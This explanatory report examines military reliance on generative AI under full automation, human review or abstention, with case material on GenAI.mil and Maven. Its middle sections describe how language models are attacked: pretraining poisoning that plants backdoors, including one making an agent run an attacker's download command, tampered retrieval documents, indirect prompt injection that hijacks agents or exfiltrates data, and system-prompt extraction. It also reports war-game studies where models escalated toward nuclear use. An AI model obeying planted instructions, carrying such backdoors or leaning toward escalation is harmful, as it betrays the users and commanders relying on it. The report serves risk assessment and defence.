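# Full automation, human review or no AI: how reliance on generative AI in military systems changes exposure to attack and failure

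## Generative AI in military work and the three degrees of reliance on it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or plans in response to requests in ordinary language. Armed forces now use it to write reports, search regulations, plan operations, defend networks and propose targets, and they must decide how much each task should depend on the model. In full automation, the model's output takes effect without a person approving it. In collaboration, or human review, a person and the model share the task, and the person can check, change or reject the model's output. Abstention means doing the task without generative AI, either always or for a period. Models make mistakes on their own, and an enemy can try to cause more. The degree of reliance largely determines how far a mistake spreads before someone stops it.

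A daily intelligence summary tells a commander in a page or two what happened overnight. A brigade headquarters might receive sixty reports in that time from patrols, drone operators and neighbouring units. Under full automation, software collects the reports, a model condenses them, and the summary goes straight to the commander. Under collaboration, the model writes the same draft, but an analyst checks it against some of the original reports, corrects what looks wrong and signs it off. Under abstention, two analysts read the sixty reports, or as many as they can, and write the summary themselves.

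Suppose that one patrol reported a bridge unsafe for heavy vehicles, but the model's draft lists it as open. With full automation, the commander reads the draft as it is and may send a convoy to the bridge. With collaboration, the analyst will probably catch the error only by opening that particular report, because nothing in the draft's wording looks wrong. With abstention, no model can garble the report, but a tired analyst can, or can run out of time before reaching it. If the network goes down, analysts who write the page by hand can keep working, while a brigade that automated it a year ago may have nobody left who has ever written one.

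### Language models, retrieval and agents

Most of the models in military use are large language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word, then train them further to follow instructions. When an officer asks for a summary, the model predicts the text in the same way. It does not look up the answer, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output as "convincing but not always correct".

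In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the request, so that the model can use them in its answer. For example, the US Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated store of approved procedures, and a recruiter can ask it which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, retrieves from whatever documents the user uploads and can also use web results, as CDO Magazine reported in *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Nobody vets the web as a whole the way someone vets a curated store. Early complaints collected in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* included a worry that cached Google results, which the tool mixed in by default,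 could spoil its answers.

An agent is a model with software tools and permission to use them. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or filling in a form. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action, until the task is finished. According to MeriTalk, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force that builds these tools inside military units, said in November 2026 that one agent had cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. He said another had cut the time for a spot report, a short message about an unfolding event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the head of the team that built the agents, and they measure only speed. A reporting process that takes 90 seconds from start to finish also leaves a person hardly any time to check the report against the information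 behind it.

Military writing uses three terms for the human role in such a system. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it, but does not approve actions in advance. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system runs. Collaboration normally puts a human in the loop. Full automation covers the other two arrangements because the output takes effect without approval in both, though a supervisor who can halt the system in time is much better than none.

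### What is in use

The GenAI.mil platform opened to US Defense Department staff in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 officials added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent describes ChatGPT Mil as intended for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

GenAI.mil had more than one million users in its first two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and over 1.6 million by late June (Department of War, 2026). In September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. The department had roughly 80,000 users of generative AI when the administration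 took office. Mazol also said that the models would move onto the secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to a top Pentagon official. Weekly users cannot outnumber total users, so at least one of the two figures is old or counts something else.

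These totals are a poor measure of reliance because they count someone who once asked for help with a memo the same as an office that can no longer produce its weekly report without the tool. The number of agents is slightly more informative, because people build agents to take over a routine. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build agents with little or no code. An official said in April that personnel had made 100,000 of them, and the department's June release put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

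In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), one official attributes the surge to staff cuts and the war with Iran, which had left offices with more work and fewer people. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, described a team too small to write a report that Congress required. He told the team to use GenAI.mil and do its best, and a week later its members called the result the best report they had written in five years. The story doesn't show how much of the text anyone checked, and short-staffed teams have the least time for checking, so this may not have been the collaboration it sounds like. The team was also judging the quality of its own report.

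The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to label drone imagery by machine, and is now the US military's main AI platform for command and control. The government owns it and the company Palantir develops it. Maven merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports into one display and marks possible targets, such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Users then compare possible responses and follow the outcome in the same software (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands under a licence that began on 1 October.

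Officials credit Maven with much of the pace of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. They say it helped the military find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*) and strike 13,000 in 38 days. The first figure works out to about 21 targets an hour. How closely anyone could examine a target at that speed depends on how many people shared the work, and the officials' figures don't include that number.

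Much of what Maven does is also not generative AI. Image-recognition software picks out vehicles in drone images and labels them rather than generating text. The publicly known generative part is Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven was using in March 2026 according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The strike figures cover the whole system, so they are evidence about its overall speed but very weak evidence about what a language model added.

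A contract dispute unrelated to Iran soon made Claude's place in Maven a problem. Anthropic wanted terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded freedom to use them for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to purge its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported. The purge order would have forced a headquarters that had built a routine around Claude to find another way to do the work, even though no enemy had attacked the network.

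France has followed a similar path on a smaller scale. Since December 2024 its armed forces ministry has run GenIAl.intradef, a platform on its own infrastructure that offers a chatbot, translation and summarising. The platform passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. For more critical work, the ministry signed a framework agreement in December 2025 with the French developer Mistral AI, which will adapt its models with the forces' own data and run them on French infrastructure. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) describes both arrangements. By October 2026 the partnership's uses included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026).

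### Office work and the use of force

Staff may use the same model to draft an arms contract and to plan a naval mission, but the errors differ in how far they can be corrected. People can fix a bad clause before signing or renegotiate it afterwards, but they cannot undo a strike. Defence officials sort the uses along these lines. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, divides them into three layers, which are enterprise operations, intelligence and warfighting. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that the department's main focus is the warfighting layer. Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, use two groups, which they acknowledge overlap. Mission functions bear directly on fighting, while enterprise functions, such as recruiting, finance and supply, keep the organisation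 running.

Administrative and operational uses overlap heavily, and the platform's name does not show which kind a task is. Maven, the targeting system, now also handles logistics, readiness and budget data, and Marines file their situation reports through it. Collins lists risk assessments that guide operational planning among the administrative tasks of Gemini on GenAI.mil, but an assessment that a planner uses to choose a road affects operations.

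A more useful test is to ask who acts on the output next and whether they can undo what they did. A travel form goes to a clerk who can send it back. The daily intelligence summary also looks like paperwork, but it is much closer to the use of force because a commander may move troops based on it. Stiles and Netessine suggest something similar when they advise teams to look first for tasks that require a lot of reading and writing but have low stakes. The advice is sound, but it requires an honest estimate of the stakes two or three steps later, and the office that produces a document is often badly placed to make one.

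### Where the three-way comparison comes from

Andrew Stiles, a technology adviser, and Serguei Netessine, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, published their report in August 2025, before GenAI.mil existed. They favour adoption, estimating that generative AI could raise the output of the department's active-duty and civilian workforce by as much as 17 percent and arguing that holding back has already harmed US security. But they worry about adopting it badly, so they propose a red-teaming exercise, in which testers play the attacker. Before signing with a vendor, a team imagines that an adversary has disabled or corrupted the tool, and judges each such scenario under full automation, collaboration and abstention.

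Efficiency can make an organisation less resilient because it leaves little slack, such as spare parts, spare people or a second way of doing things. Slack can look wasteful, but the organisation depends on it when something unexpected happens. Chris Daehnick, a former US Air Force colonel, says that "war is inherently wasteful" and that over-optimising creates vulnerabilities. A force that has tuned its resupply to an AI system's predictions will do well as long as the war resembles past experience. If the war changes or the system goes down, the force has no margin left. Daehnick compares such a force with over-centralised command, which can stop functioning under stress.

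Stiles and Netessine use maintenance to show that dependence is not always bad. Much military equipment goes in for service on a fixed schedule, which crews track on handwritten forms. Sensors on a transmission can pick up the noise of wearing gears, and software that reads the sensors can flag the vehicle for service before it breaks down, which makes the force harder to surprise. The trade-off between efficiency and resilience therefore has to be judged for each function, and they say that in some cases a team that could rebuild its systems around generative AI should not do so.

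From this they conclude that collaboration will be "the safest and most resilient" way to implement the tools "in the near term". They want people at both the data input and output stages to spot suspicious trends and possible threats. In the brigade's case, one person would check the overnight reports for planted fakes before the model received them, and another would check the draft before it went out.

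This is an expectation, since the passage reports no exercise, experiment or incident that compares the three designs. The argument about slack does count against full automation, because an organisation that depends totally on a tool cannot do the task if it loses the tool. The argument gives much less support to the idea that people at the input and output will notice corrupted data or a wrong answer, and experiments with human reviewers provide direct evidence on that question. It also does not show that collaboration is better than abstention. Taken literally, the claim ranks ways of implementing the tools, and a unit that abstains has not implemented them. If slack makes a force resilient, a unit that still writes its summary by hand has plenty of it. Preferring collaboration on grounds of *safety* requires a further premise that the model makes the work better than people alone would,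 as the sensors do for the transmission, and by enough to outweigh the new ways in which it can fail or be attacked.

The "near term" also has no stated end date, and the models on GenAI.mil in late 2026 are considerably more capable than those of August 2025. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for automating, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for a reviewer to see.

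### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Total, partial and no dependence are convenient labels for points on a scale, and most real systems lie somewhere along it. The standard description of this scale predates language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be set separately anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can automate information gathering completely and still leave the decision to a person.

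Applied to the intelligence summary, the scheme separates designs that a single word like "collaboration" would run together.

| Stage | Full automation | Analyst edits the model's draft | Model only finds the reports | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring: collecting the night's reports | Model | Model | Model | People |
| Analysing: condensing them | Model | Model | People | People |
| Choosing: what the commander needs to know | Model | Model, then analyst | People | People |
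| Acting: sending the page | Software | Analyst | People | People |

Both middle columns describe collaboration, but they can fail in different ways. If the search misses the patrol report about the bridge, both fail, because nobody in either case knows that the report exists. If the search finds the report but the model garbles it, only the second column fails, because in the third an analyst reads the report itself. For the same reason, an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the summarising step against a unit whose model only finds documents.

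Language models fit the scheme worst in the third row. Condensing sixty reports into one page is supposed to be analysis, but the commander never hears about whatever the model leaves out. The analyst who edits the draft can strike or reword a sentence, but she can restore a missing one only if she knows from another source that it is missing. The model's draft therefore already settles part of the choice that the design assigns to her.

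Maven's software gathers the feeds and marks possible targets, so the first two stages are highly automated. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax. That makes Maven a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses and recommends while a person makes the formal decision. Palantir's statement covers only the third stage, and it would be true whether people scrutinised every target carefully or approved a list at 21 targets an hour because the software had seldom been wrong so far.

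Parasuraman and colleagues anticipated the difficulty. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and that it can place new coordination demands on the operator. They therefore made the effect on human performance the primary test of a design, with the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision as secondary tests. The analyst in the second column now proofreads one page instead of reading sixty reports. This takes a different skill, and she does it without the knowledge of the night's events that she used to get from the reports. A design that looks safe because a person controls the third stage can fail the primary test if the first two stages have left that person with nothing to check the output against.

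## How these systems are attacked and how they fail without an attacker

The US government's standard vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the attacker's goal and access. An attack on availability stops people using the system, an attack on integrity makes it produce what the attacker chooses, and an attack on privacy extracts information it holds. For generative AI they add misuse, which means getting past limits the system's owner set. An attacker may control some of the training data, some of the documents the model will read, or the model itself, or may only be able to send it questions.

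The taxonomy leaves out flaws that no attacker causes, such as ordinary inaccuracy. If a headquarters copied it into its risk register, the register would cover a bridge report planted by an attacker but not a model's own mistake about a bridge.

### One request, from training data to reader

On a night with sixty reports, the brigade analyst asks the assistant to summarise them and to list the bridges that can carry heavy vehicles.

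The model that handles her request was trained on text its developer collected from the public web, and anyone who can publish a web page can add to that text. The developer then trained the model further, and a contractor may have adapted it to military documents. At either step, an insider or a dishonest supplier could plant a hidden behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such behaviour persisted after customers retrained the model for their own purposes.

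Next, retrieval software selects what the model will read: the patrol reports, a database of bridges, perhaps some web pages. An enemy with a captured radio can file a false report, but this ordinary deception would work just as well on an analyst working by hand. A newer possibility is a report containing text meant for the model rather than the analyst.

The software then joins everything into one long text, usually starting with the designers' standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the analyst's request and the documents. The model receives all of it through the same channel, and nothing in the format reliably separates instructions from evidence. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in these applications to this lack of separation. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and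 the database runs it. Somebody with a stolen login doesn't need to inject instructions, because they can type requests as the analyst.

The model uses the combined text to produce an answer or, if it is an agent, an action such as a query to the logistics database. Whatever an adversary changed earlier now takes effect with the analyst's permissions. The page reaches the analyst last. An adversary can do little to her directly, but can file two hundred sham reports on the same night so that she has no time to open the report about the bridge.

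### Losing the tool

Loss of service from jamming, a cut cable or an overloaded server is the easiest failure to notice, because the analyst sees an error message and knows she must write the summary another way. The largest models normally run in distant data centres, so a headquarters that depends on a contested radio link can lose the assistant even when the assistant is working. Overload can also happen without an attack, because a crisis sends every staff to the same portal at once. Users can also lose a supplier, as Claude's users did when the Pentagon ordered it removed.

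Attackers can also use documents to disrupt a system's availability. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which planted text made a model do a long, pointless task before answering, or stopped it from using its search tool.

A total outage is obvious, but a person reading only the output will probably miss a partial one, because the assistant keeps working. If the link to the bridge database drops, or planted text blocks the search, while the model stays up, the assistant may still produce a complete-looking page from the remaining reports, in the usual layout and tone. Unless the software lists which sources responded, the analyst cannot tell whether no bridges were damaged that night or no bridge reports arrived.

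### Poison in the training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model trains on or retrieves. Earlier studies of web-scale training assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They matched the amount of training text to each model's size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They then added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,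 each of which paired a trigger phrase with random nonsense.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so success depended much more on the number of documents than on their share of the text. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned a later training stage of an existing 8-billion-parameter model. That backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

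The study's best-known backdoor only made a model produce gibberish. It did not make the model state a falsehood, leak a file or take an action. An analyst would notice the fault at once, so in practice this is another way of losing the tool. The team did not test whether this backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, additional training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, well short of today's leading models, so the experiment does not establish ExecutiveGov's later claim to defence readers that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size".

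A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether poison survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison linked a trigger to one command that downloads and runs whatever program the attacker has put at a certain address.

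The link survived the clean training. When test requests contained one type of trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of them, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

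That high figure is for a trigger made of ordinary text, a folder path containing the target company's name. Such paths occur naturally on the company's own machines, so the attacker doesn't need access to them. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads, worked for only 10.5 percent of requests. Poisoned text written as plain technical prose was also usually more effective than poisoned text that imitated chat transcripts, which makes filtering out suspicious formats a less promising defense.

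Neither study shows that a few hundred poisoned documents can make an agent reliably take a harmful action. A tenth of a percent of that training text is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times what the 250 documents contained. At the lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried, about half a million tokens, attacks sometimes succeeded but were far from reliable. However, success rose with model size in every configuration they tried, so results from the small models in these experiments give little reassurance about larger ones.

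Attackers can poison public training data cheaply. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and allied agencies, describes two methods. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired address controls what later downloaders receive from it. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a known schedule, so an attacker can make malicious edits shortly before a copy is made, leaving no time to correct them. The guidance estimates that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. These figures are estimates of what is possible, and the agencies do not describe an enemy doing this to a military model.

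### Tampering with what the model reads

An attacker who changes a document in a retrieval store doesn't have to guess how a model will be trained, and the change takes effect with the next question. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single crafted document in a store steered a model's answers. In the brigade's case, that document could be an entry in the bridge database. The analyst would see a fluent answer that accurately cites the planted entry, and she could detect the attack only if she knew that the entry didn't belong there.

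Propagandists try something similar on the open web. The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite sites associated with the network. These citations do not show that the network's articles entered any model's training data or affect answers given without a web search, because chatbots often find the pages they link to by searching.

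The choice of design affects how users are exposed to the network's claims. GenAI.mil can draw on web results, so its users may see content from the network's pages at any time. A recruiter using a chatbot with a curated document store can see the claims only if the underlying model was trained on them. Web results do show the source's address, so a reader who recognises it can discard the answer.

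### Instructions hidden in documents

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the model into material it will process for someone else. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in documents, which makes models less likely to follow them but doesn't prevent it. Attackers can hide the text in a part of a file that people don't normally see, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to another page for the rest. Vassilev and colleagues list wrong summaries, suppressed sources and hijacked agents among the demonstrated effects. They also describe how an infected email could make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

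Military paperwork can cause the same failure without an attacker. A standard operating procedure consists largely of directives, and Stiles and Netessine warn that a model may mistake them for instructions from its user. The model then gives a nonsensical or wrong answer and cannot identify the cause for the reader.

The most informative published tests come from system cards, the documents companies release with a model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that measures how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results.

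| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic published the comparison and came first in it, although an outside firm built the test. In the card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes it as the company's most robust so far on this benchmark.

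A single attempt to plant instructions succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time. That rate is very good for someone who opens a few web pages a day. But an enemy who knows that a headquarters feeds captured documents or open-source reports into a model can plant instructions in 500 of them and, at that rate, expect about one to work.

Browser agents have improved fastest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The scenarios are Anthropic's own, and zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of around 2 percent. The same article says OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

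Much of the protection also comes from safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31 percent for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5 percent, and it fell to zero with extended reasoning switched off. A ministry that licenses a model and builds its own software around it may not get the lower rate.

OpenAI has published less. According to VentureBeat, it gave one robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. The score covers attacks OpenAI already knew about that arrive through connectors, the links between a chatbot and services such as email. Anthropic tested against an attacker that adapts to what the model does, which is much closer to how a hostile intelligence service would work. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and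 Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when the attack comes through the chat window and more when it comes through tools or outside content. Military assistants mostly face the second kind. None of these figures covers the government versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok that GenAI.mil runs.

When an injection succeeds against a summarising tool, the analyst sees a summary that looks normal but omits a bridge or wrongly marks one as open. When it succeeds against an agent, she may see a correct summary while the agent also does something she did not ask for. She cannot detect either attack from the output alone. She would have to check the original documents to find the error in the summary, and the agent's record of actions to find what else it did. Some of the planted text may be invisible even in the original documents.

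### Leaks, and secrets built from harmless records

Several of the same attacks can also steal information. Vassilev and colleagues describe how planted text could make an assistant inside an email program forward messages to an attacker, and how researchers made a model send a user's uploaded data to an attacker-controlled address. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account. A user who asked for a summary would still get it, so only somebody watching network traffic or the agent's actions would notice the theft.

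A person with access can also extract information by asking the system for it. In some tests, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60 percent of the system prompts that designers had meant to keep hidden. The same approach can extract documents that a retrieval system was only supposed to summarise.

A closed network removes the easiest way out for stolen data, but it doesn't stop a model from revealing sensitive information by combining records that are harmless one at a time. Any clerk in a division might be able to see fuel deliveries, cancelled leave, ration orders and a request for winter clothing. Together, these records may show which battalion is about to move, and roughly when. Intelligence analysts have always combined records this way, but it used to take days of reading. An assistant connected to all four sets of records lets any user do it by typing a question.

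NSA's joint guidance advises that the output of an AI system should generally carry the same classification as its input. That rule works for a summary of a secret report but fails for the battalion, because the conclusion is more sensitive than any of the inputs. Here the user sees the leak in the answer on her screen, but she may well not recognise it as one because she had access to every source behind it.

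### Failing with no enemy involved

If a patrol report gives a bridge's location but not its load limit, the model may fill in a limit typical of such bridges. The analyst sees a specific, plausible number in the same style as the correct ones. She may catch it if she knows the bridge, and she can look the number up if the draft cites its sources, but otherwise she has no reason to question it.

Models also get worse when the data they receive no longer resemble their training data, which the agencies call data drift. One of their examples is an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres. Drift produces no error message and the output looks as good as before, so somebody has to compare it with events over weeks to see the decline.

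The agencies suggest using the speed of a change to tell drift from an attack, because a slow decline is more likely to be drift and an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable for a bank or a hospital but works much less well for an army, because the first day of a war changes every report at once even if nobody has tampered with the data. A backdoor, by contrast, doesn't change performance until its trigger appears.

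Advice on whether to escalate a crisis is hard to judge because there is seldom a right answer to compare it with, so researchers have tested models in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a game with eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each simulated day, the copies chose from 27 actions ranging from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models over 14 simulated days in three scenarios, which began with neutral conditions, an invasion or a cyberattack.

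All five models escalated, sometimes even from the neutral start, and often in jumps that were hard to predict. They tended towards arms races, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no army would sensibly deploy. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with models simulating them in a fictional US–China crisis. The models made broadly similar choices to the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers considerably.

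Those models are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much less so in games with a deadline.

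A nuclear crisis between two leaders is a different game from one with eight nations and a long menu of peaceful options, so this isn't strictly a replication. A game that starts on the edge of nuclear war will also produce more nuclear use. None of the three studies measured what happens when a model advises a real staff, and a model asked to play a leader in a fictional crisis may be imitating crisis fiction. Still, the newer models were no less prone to escalate. The deadline result is also uncomfortable, since requests from an operations room nearly always have a deadline.

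A planner using such a model would see a recommended course of action with sensible-sounding reasons. Anyone would notice a proposal to use a nuclear weapon, but a slight lean towards the more aggressive option would be hard to spot because each recommendation is defensible when read alone. The lean would show only if somebody gave the model the same crisis many times, varying the wording and the deadline, and counted how often it chose each option.

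## Estimating how many errors take effect under each design

Before choosing between full automation, human review and no AI for a task, a headquarters can roughly estimate how many errors would take effect under each. Staff break the task into stages, mark the ones the model performs, and multiply a few rates together. Finding rates that apply to the task is much harder than the arithmetic.

### Mapping the task

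Stiles and Netessine begin with a process map, which shows the steps of a task in order. Organisations draw these maps whenever they install new software, but usually include only what people do with a screen or a form. A language model can also take over mental steps, such as reading a stack of documents and drawing an overall conclusion from them, so whoever draws the map has to ask people what they do before they start typing.

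Their example follows a naval aviation crew through a flight. On the day of the mission, the crew makes an operational plan and gathers information on the weather, the aircraft's maintenance state and official hazard notices for pilots. It then calculates how much power the aircraft will have and holds a briefing. After landing, it enters data about the mission. A former naval aviator told them that even routine flights need extensive preparation, and that crews cope by splitting up the work or setting aside more time.

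Stiles and Netessine leave out steps that a language model can't do, such as carrying a data device to the helicopter, however much the mission depends on them. They also leave out tasks whose difficulty varies too widely to score, such as analysing satellite images, where one set may need a human expert and the next may not.

The team scores the remaining steps using a Relative Value Assessment, which gives each step a score for cognitive load and a score for impact. Cognitive load combines how hard the reasoning is with how much work the step takes. Impact combines the step's effect on the unit's performance measures, such as cost or schedule, with the harm a bad outcome could do. The team can weight these components to suit its priorities. Steps with high cognitive load and low impact are the strongest early candidates for generative AI. The team then chooses automation, collaboration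 or no AI for each step.

This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show how far to trust a model. The scores only compare steps on the same chart, so a mistake in a "low-impact" step of flight preparation could still kill the crew. Stiles and Netessine warn against treating the high-load, low-impact corner of the chart as a fixed threshold. Merging performance measures with risk can also hide a dangerous step. The power calculation may have almost no effect on a squadron's cost and schedule figures, but a mistake in it could leave a heavily loaded helicopter unable to hover. Averaging the two would place the step somewhere in the middle, which the team can avoid by looking at the risk score separately.

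The risk score also comes from people's past successes and failures at each step, so it is weak evidence about how often a model will fail or what an enemy could do to it. The estimate needs a separate error rate for each stage the model performs, and small rates add up. If a model handles four stages before take-off and gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time, independently, about 8 percent of flights leave with at least one mistake.

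The map may also show that a stage needs ordinary software instead of a generative model. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on financial calculations. Python code got all 100 right, Mistral-7B, a small language model, got 29, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 49 of 50. Even one error would be hard to accept in a power calculation when a conventional program makes none.

### The basic arithmetic

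Let *N* be the number of items in a task and *q* the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of those wrong outputs that a reviewer lets through. Staff working without AI make errors at a rate *h*.

Under full automation every wrong output takes effect, so the number of errors is *N* × *q*. Under review it is *N* × *q* × *m*. Under abstention it is *h* times the number of items that staff have time to handle, and the rest go undone.

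Suppose a corps headquarters receives 1,000 reports a day and must turn each into an entry that planners will use. The model normally gets 2 percent of the entries wrong. After someone corrupts a source that both the model and many of the reports draw on, by one of the routes already described, the model's error rate rises to 20 percent. Without AI, the staff can handle 300 reports a day and get 5 percent of them wrong. All these numbers are invented, including the 60 percent miss rate for hurried reviewers in the table.

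The other two miss rates come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which estimated how often West Point cadets (8.3 percent) and members of the public (18.2 percent) followed wrong AI advice in an aircraft-identification task. Both rates are statistically adjusted and come from a laboratory task that has little in common with checking reports, so they are only illustrations.

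| Design | Errors, 2% of outputs wrong | Errors, 20% of outputs wrong | Reports left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| Review, *m* = 8.3% | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Review, *m* = 18.2% | 3.6 | 36.4 | 0 |
| Hurried review, *m* = 60% | 12 | 120 | 0 |
| No AI, 300 reports at *h* = 5% | 15 | 15 | 700 |

With the laboratory miss rates, human review results in the fewest errors on a normal day. But review removes a fixed proportion of errors, so when corruption multiplies the model's mistakes by ten, it also multiplies the ones reviewers miss by ten. On the corrupted day, hurried reviewers let through 120 errors, six times as many as the unreviewed model makes on a normal day.

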